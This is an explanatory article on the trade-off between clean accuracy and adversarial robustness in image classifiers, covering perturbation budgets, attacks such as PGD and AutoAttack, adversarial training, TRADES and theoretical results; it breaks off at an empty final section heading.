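# Combining accuracy and adversarial robustness in one classifier score, and the trade-off between them

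## What do clean accuracy and adversarial robustness measure?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Since about 2014, many have also measured its adversarial robustness, which is how well its labels hold up when someone alters the inputs slightly to cause mistakes. Training that raises robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the more accurate of two classifiers is often the less robust. Several researchers have proposed combining the two measures into one score. The meaning of that score depends on what each measure captures, and "robustness" can refer to several different quantities.

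### Images, perturbations and budgets

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns the list into ten scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The test set consists of 10,000 photographs not used for training. Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

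An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They attributed the effect to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, an adversary who shifts every input by ε in the most harmful direction moves the unit's output by εmn. Each shift is small, but the total grows with n, and images have thousands of inputs. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it does far less damage.

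Researchers measure the size of the adversary's perturbation δ (the list of changes to all the input values) with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε caps the chosen norm. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the field's main public leaderboard, which is built around these budgets.

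An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary move each of the 3,072 values up or down by as many as eight of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the adversary move a single value by half its range, or every value by a little over two steps. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. The budget also has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an adversary who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. These norms also don't cover everything an adversary might do. A slight rotation, for example, changes many pixel values by a lot. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, treat the right set of perturbations as depending on the application.

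### Stability, robust accuracy and distance

If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and no perturbation within the budget changes that label, the prediction is stable, even if the photograph doesn't show a dog. Prediction stability is the share of inputs with stable predictions. Robust accuracy is stricter because it counts only the inputs that the classifier labels *correctly* under every allowed perturbation. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) named robust accuracy "astuteness" to distinguish it from stability. The terms are still used inconsistently. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "robust" at a point if its prediction there is stable, but also uses "robust accuracy" as a synonym for astuteness.

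Every test image falls into one of four groups, and each measure counts different ones:

| Answer on the unaltered image | Answer under allowed perturbations | Clean accuracy | Prediction stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Never changes | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Correct | Changes for at least one | Counts | – | – |
| Wrong | Never changes | – | Counts | – |
| Wrong | Changes for at least one | – | – | – |

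An image in the last row scores zero even if some perturbation makes the classifier's answer correct, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged.

A classifier that labels every image "cat" shows the difference between prediction stability and robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its 10 classes, so this classifier has a clean accuracy of 10%, a prediction stability of 100% and a robust accuracy of 10% at any perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues note that only a constant classifier can be stable around every possible input, since any other classifier has a decision boundary, and small changes to inputs near it can change the prediction. The constant classifier is a useful test of a proposed score, because a score that ranks it highly is mostly measuring stability.

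Robust accuracy passes that test on CIFAR-10 but not on every possible task. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates between two classes on successive intervals of width ε. A perturbation of at most ε can therefore move any input into an interval of the other class. A classifier with 100% clean accuracy has 0% robust accuracy, while a constant classifier gets 50% on both, and no classifier can have higher robust accuracy than 50%.

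The remaining quantity is the distance from an input to the nearest change of label, meaning the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average of this distance over all inputs. Like stability, this average ignores the true labels. An earlier definition used the smallest perturbation that causes a *misclassification*, which makes the distance zero for any input the classifier already gets wrong. An example in the paper shows that a classifier can have perfect clean accuracy even when this distance is very small. Each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier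 that adds up the pixel values labels all the images correctly. Its distance is a√d, where d is the number of pixels, so if a is small enough, an invisible change in brightness changes the predicted label of every image.

Ranking classifiers by average distance can also give a different order from ranking them by robust accuracy at a fixed budget. For example, suppose two classifiers both label every clean image correctly. The first classifier's prediction changes at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.030 on every image, while the second's changes at 0.010 on half the images and at 0.040 on the rest. The first has the larger average distance, 0.030 against 0.025, but at the standard budget of 0.031 its robust accuracy is 0% and the second's is 50%. The rankings differ because the average depends on the size of every distance, while robust accuracy depends only on how many distances exceed the budget.

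### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues write the relation between the two accuracies in terms of errors:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error on the left is 100% minus the robust accuracy, and the natural error is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly when they are unaltered but mislabels under some allowed perturbation. This share is the second row of the table. The paper states the identity for two classes, but the table shows that it holds for any number.

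The usual example is the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, generally dated to 2018. Zhang and colleagues list it at 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy. Its natural error is 12.70 points and its boundary error is 87.30 − 47.04 = 40.26 points, which add up to a robust error of 52.96 points. In a test set of 10,000 images, the network classifies 8,730 clean images correctly, and the attack overturns 4,026 of those answers, nearly half, leaving 4,704 correct.

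Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the boundary error cannot be negative. Robust accuracy already combines correctness and stability, since an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly and keeps that label under attack. Adding clean accuracy to it, or multiplying the two, therefore counts correctness twice. There may be good reasons to do that, but the resulting score does not combine two independent qualities.

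### How researchers estimate robust accuracy

Clean accuracy can be measured in one pass through the test set, but robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. In practice, researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a harmful perturbation, and count the images on which it fails. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack may lower it. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which are often well below the true value.

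The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest of the common attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues compute how the network's loss L (a measure of how wrong its answer is) changes with each input value, then move every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label and θ the network's weights. FGSM needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

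Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the same move in smaller steps of size α. After each step it projects the result back into the allowed region, an operation written Π:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The extra steps lower the measured accuracy. When Mądry and colleagues tested their own network, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The figure of 47.04% from Zhang and colleagues also comes from twenty steps, but with a smaller step size.

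PGD can also fail badly when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and gives the attack no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this by dividing one network's scores by a constant, which made PGD much more effective without changing the network's predicted classes.

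AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's logits are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In one test, a network kept 20.44% accuracy against the most effective single attack and 18.50% against all four. The second figure is lower because some images that withstood the single attack were misclassified under another.

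Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published defences without randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The Mądry network's robust accuracy fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Subtracting 44.04% from the network's clean accuracy in the same test, 87.14%, gives a boundary error of 43.10 points. The effect of the choice of attack is clearest in a single network that Zhang and colleagues trained with their own method, TRADES. They reported robust accuracies for it ranging from 81.58% under an older attack to 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack later reduced the figure to 53.08%.

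AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but weakening it even slightly can raise the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one of its four attacks and cut the steps from 100 to 40, and reported accuracies about half a point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each classifier. It excludes some kinds of classifier, such as those that answer partly at random, because their designs tend to defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much harder to fool.

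Papers on robustness now normally report clean accuracy alongside accuracy under AutoAttack or a similar attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the leaderboard and reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model's natural error is 6.4 points, but its boundary error is still about 18.3 points, so most of the possible improvement is on images that it already labels correctly without an attack.

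### Adversarial training

Natural training adjusts a network's weights to make the loss small on unaltered images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst perturbed version of each image. Mądry and colleagues state this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the adversary looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with PGD. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they ran seven PGD steps from a random starting point within the budget, then updated the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies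 this update when the loss is smooth and the inner solution is exact. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large enough network. At large budgets, networks trained against FGSM learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could become constant classifiers, predicting the same class for every image, although natural training gave the same networks good accuracy.

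The min-max objective has no separate term for clean accuracy. Unaltered images enter it only as the case δ = 0, one of the allowed perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used an objective that weighted the losses on clean and FGSM images equally. Trained with the min-max objective alone, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with natural training.

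## Why can training for robustness lower clean accuracy?

The absence of unaltered images from training can't fully explain the drop in clean accuracy. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues ran it, uses only perturbed images, so Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in 2018 by leaving half of each training batch unaltered. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their network reached 92.20% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy with natural training, 79.57% and 41.93% with adversarial training, and 84.72% and 37.56% with the mixed batches. Compared with adversarial training, the mixed batches raised clean accuracy by about five points, still short of natural training, and lowered robust accuracy by more than four.

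Tsipras and colleagues proposed another explanation. A network can raise its clean accuracy by relying on patterns that an adversary can easily reverse. Adversarial training stops the network from using those patterns, so it loses the accuracy they contributed. They describe a small classification problem in which this drop in accuracy can be calculated exactly.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

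The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The strong feature x₁ equals the label with probability p. The other d features are weak. Each is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted very slightly (by η) towards the label.

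Suppose that d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise but preserves the shift toward the label. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the sign of this average has a clean accuracy of 99.87%.

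Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η, and moves each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label. The mean of the weak features' average goes from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

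The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy uses both sources, weighing the sign of the strong feature against the average of the weak ones according to how reliable each is. With these numbers, it gains very little robustness from the strong feature:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible on clean inputs | 99.95% | about 0.6% |
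| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

### The theorem and why more data does not help

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

In the proof, let α be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and β its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature doesn't. The clean error is then pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.

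The adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. An attacked input whose strong feature is right is then indistinguishable from a clean input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier misclassifies such clean inputs at rate β, so its accuracy on the attacked inputs is only β. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong is α, its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most pβ + (1 − p)α. Because p is at least ½, this is no more than p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

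With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% means δ = 0.01, so robust accuracy can be at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The strong-feature classifier reaches this last limit, so the bound is tight there. The conflict disappears only if p = 1, when the strong feature alone gives perfect accuracy.

The bound covers every possible classifier, including one built with full knowledge of how the data are generated, so unlimited training data would not remove it. In a model that Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018, by contrast, robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification, but Tsipras and colleagues note that a classifier with unlimited data can be both accurate and robust.

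The paper also compares natural and adversarial training of a linear classifier with a standard loss, assuming that the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975. Natural training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs. The attack changes each weak feature's average contribution from η to η − ε, which is negative, so the best weight for that feature is zero. As a rough rule, a feature helps against an adversary only if its correlation with the label exceeds ε.

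Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same threshold in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens. The naturally trained classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain correlation. They also trained a classifier naturally on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

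### When features differ by degrees

The features in this model are either safe from the adversary or completely reversible. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analyses data in which fragility is a matter of degree. Feature i has a mean of μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, with variance σᵢ² in both. If the features vary independently and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy is linear, with weights

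$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau}$$

The number τ is zero when there is no adversary and rises with the budget. Kumano credits closely related formulas to papers from 2019 and 2020.

A feature with a small mean can be very useful if its variance is tiny, because natural training can give it a very large weight. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. Without an adversary, the best weights are 1 and 40, and clean accuracy is 98.7%. An ℓ2 budget of 0.3 cuts this classifier's robust accuracy to about 0.1%, because the heavily weighted feature is easy to push across zero. The best τ for that budget is about 0.395, which changes the weights to 0.72 and 0.25. Robust accuracy rises to 76%, but clean accuracy drops to 85%.

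If all the variances are equal, τ shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so the classifier's predictions stay the same and there is no trade-off. The trade-off in this setting comes from features that differ in reliability in a way that doesn't match the adversary's distance metric.

Kumano studies transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in the prompt, and proves that adversarial training can lower their clean accuracy even with infinitely many training tasks and examples. In experiments on real photographs, adversarial training raised average robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% on two-class tasks from the Caltech-256 collection, and lowered average clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On tasks from Tiny ImageNet, average robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and average clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

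### The striped intervals and the TRADES loss

In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, where the label alternates between intervals of width ε, a single feature is enough to produce a trade-off. The classifier with the best clean accuracy has a robust error of 1, all of it boundary error. Always predicting the same class lowers the robust error to ½, all of it natural error.

The trade-off arises in this example because the stripes are narrow. If each were 10ε wide, only the inputs within ε of an edge would be vulnerable. The perfect classifier would then have a robust accuracy of about 80% and would do better than the constant one on both measures. How far the example applies to photographs therefore depends on how far apart real image classes are, and critics argue that they are well separated.

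Zhang and colleagues used the split into natural and boundary error to design a training method, TRADES, that lets the trainer choose a position on the trade-off. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))\Big]$$

Here f(X) is the network's output on the clean image X, and Y is the true label. The term 𝓛(f(X), Y) is the ordinary loss on the clean image and stands in for the natural error. The other term compares f(X) with the network's output on X′, the perturbed image that changes the output most. This term is large when a small perturbation can change the prediction, so it stands in for the boundary error.

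The paper justifies this substitution for two classes, where the sign of a single output gives the predicted class. If the adversary can flip a prediction, f(X) and f(X′) have opposite signs for some allowed X′. The two-class version of the comparison term applies a loss to their product, and that loss is at least 1 when the product is zero or negative. Averaged over all inputs, the term is therefore at least as large as the boundary error, so making the term small also makes the boundary error small.

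The comparison term measures stability without using the true label, so a constant classifier would minimize it. Only the ordinary loss trains the network to predict the correct label. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues instead has a single term, which compares the output on the perturbed image with the true label.

Lowering the parameter λ gives the comparison term more weight. In the striped example, training tends towards the best clean classifier as λ goes to infinity and towards the constant classifier as λ goes to zero. The paper reports its settings as 1/λ, so a higher number means more emphasis on stability.

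Zhang and colleagues trained networks at ten settings on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and measured robust accuracy with PGD. They used a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 for CIFAR-10, and a smaller network with a budget of 0.1 for MNIST.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
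| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 99.33% | 93.87% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 99.31% | 94.32% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2.0 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 4.0 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy as 1/λ increased. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11.18 points of robust accuracy and removed 1.75 points of clean accuracy, or about 0.16 clean points lost per robust point gained. Between 2 and 3, the network lost close to one clean point for each robust point gained. Between 4 and 5, it lost 1.18 clean points and gained 0.39 robust points, a gain close to the paper's reported uncertainty for these figures. Across the whole sweep, natural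 error rose from 8.69% to 18.28%, while boundary error fell from 64.78% to 31.08%.

On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point while robust accuracy rose by 4.56 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the task is easier. The small perturbation budget probably also helped. At a larger budget of 0.3, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the MNIST network that Tsipras and colleagues used from 99.31% to 97.37%.

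### Predictive but fragile patterns in photographs

Tsipras and colleagues wrote the weak features into their model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for similar features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

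$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature, in their terminology, is useful but not robustly useful. In the worked example with p = 0.95, the strong feature's correlation with the label is 0.90, and the attack reduces it only to 0.84. The same attack changes a weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to −0.03, so that feature is non-robust.

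To find out whether such features are predictive in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a new class at random and perturbed the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a naturally trained network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class. A person might see an almost unchanged picture of a dog labelled "truck". A new network trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content of the training images had almost no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

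Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed rule that gave every image the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned from visible content would misclassify nearly every test image, but the new network reached 43.7% accuracy.

They also built a dataset meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal representation of both. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Natural training on this dataset gave 85.40% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On the original images, natural training gave 95.25% and 0%, and adversarial training gave 90.83% and 70.90%. When they used a naturally trained network to build the dataset instead, natural training on it gave 87.68% clean accuracy and no robustness.

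These experiments support Tsipras and colleagues' explanation of the trade-off. Ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns that help a network classify new images, so a network that has to ignore them has less information to use. The experiments do not show that a trade-off is inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which natural training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one with perfect accuracy and robustness.

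### Later tests of the non-robust-feature account

Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and found that a new network couldn't learn anything useful from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both this result and that of Ilyas and colleagues. Training on relabelled images of the type Ilyas and colleagues used gave 62.0% and 33.4% test accuracy, while training on relabelled images with perturbations specific to one network gave 11.3% and 7.8%. Crawford and colleagues call the network-specific examples "adversarial bugs".

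To estimate how common the bugs are, they attacked a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network and ran the resulting images through four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug if the other networks' outputs barely changed. By a fairly loose threshold, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. Almost every successful attack at 8/255, the standard budget, therefore exploited patterns that the networks had in common.

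The distinction helps explain why some robustness seems to come without a loss of clean accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Earlier work found that it gives some robustness at small attack budgets without lowering clean accuracy. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the shared patterns harder to manipulate, which took an average ℓ∞ change of 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. Removing bugs takes away no predictive information, whereas adversarial training also changes which patterns the network uses.

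Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the fragile patterns are really features. They trained networks on images built to contain only non-robust features, using methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They tested how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned. On Tiny ImageNet, supervised training on these images kept 64.5% of the accuracy from the original images, but contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image, kept only 7.4%. For images built from robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

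That is a serious objection to treating these patterns as part of what an image means, but it matters less for the trade-off. Clean accuracy measures performance on a supervised task, so using a shortcut that works on the test set raises clean accuracy, and training a network to stop using it lowers clean accuracy.

The "robust" dataset has held up less well. Li and colleagues found that networks trained naturally on it had little robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 again exploited shared patterns, so the network had evidently learned fragile features from images meant to exclude them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible explanation. It argues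 that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the larger patterns that people recognise. If so, a dataset cannot be split cleanly into robust and non-robust parts.

Despite these complications, the account remains standard. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) cites the work of Tsipras and Ilyas and their colleagues to explain why the trade-off persists.

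### The effect of the amount of training data

Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training examples and found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training examples. One explanation is that it acts as data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images. With few examples, a network can pick up accidental patterns, and training on perturbed images discourages this. With many examples, training on unaltered images can separate predictive patterns from accidental ones. Some of these predictive patterns are fragile, and adversarial training suppresses them.

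Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved a similar result for two simple statistical models with ℓ∞ attacks. In these models, more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard classifiers, although many researchers had expected it to narrow the gap. They also worked out whether and when the gap starts to narrow.

Enough data can also remove the loss of clean accuracy entirely. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studied a problem of predicting a number rather than a class. With small samples, adversarial training could help by cancelling noise. In another version of the problem it hurt, because it led to a more complicated solution than natural training did. With unlimited data, both methods reached the best possible solution, so the loss in this problem came entirely from having too few examples. This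 doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which covers a problem where no solution can be both accurate and robust.

For some attacks, adversarial training on a small sample can lower even robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this for motion blur and lighting changes on photographs of birds, and for an attack that masks part of a CIFAR-10 image. Training against stronger versions of the bird-image attacks made predictions slightly more stable, but clean error rose by more than this gain, so total robust error increased. With enough examples, adversarial training improved robust accuracy.

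Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, give evidence that the usual training procedure loses some clean accuracy unnecessarily. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and selected the training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. When they reduced the training perturbations on these images to that tenth, clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy barely changed. Reducing the perturbations on the other images greatly lowered robustness. They conclude that full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary make the boundary needlessly complicated, which hurts accuracy on new images. They attribute this to a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in the network's internal representation. The experiment is better evidence for the unnecessary loss than for this explanation,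 since smaller perturbations on borderline images could help for other reasons.

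## Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for data in which the two classes overlap. If the classes in real photographs lie far enough apart, the theorem does not apply, and one classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four image collections and concluded that the trade-off is not inherent.

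### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. An adversary with a budget below r then cannot turn inputs from two classes into the same image. To check real data, they found the nearest training image with a different label for every training image and every test image, using ℓ∞ distance. These are the smallest distances they found, leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images:

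| Collection | Training image to training image | Test image to training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. In CIFAR-10, the distance between the closest two training images with different labels is almost seven times the budget, which gives an r of 0.106.

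They then proved that r-separated classes always allow a perfect classifier. It measures the distance from an input x to each class and picks the nearest class:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f_i(x)$$

Here 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all inputs that class i can produce. For an input of class y, f_y is 0 and every other f_i is at least 2, because the classes are 2r apart. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by less than r changes each f_i by less than 1. So f_y stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the classifier still predicts y. Its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy at any budget below r are therefore both 100%.

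This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the two proofs assume different data. In the Tsipras model, the weak features contain unbounded Gaussian noise and the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign. Inputs from the two classes can therefore be arbitrarily close, which makes r zero. The striped intervals of Zhang and colleagues touch, so r is zero there too. Both theorems are correct, and the dispute is over which kind of data photographs resemble.

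Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, developed a more general test for finite collections. Examples from different classes conflict if the adversary could turn them all into the same input, since no classifier can then label them all correctly. They use the full pattern of conflicts to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on the collection. If there are no conflicts, the minimum is zero. Yang and colleagues note that earlier calculations of this kind gave a minimum of zero for standard image collections at typical budgets.

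### Classes that overlap

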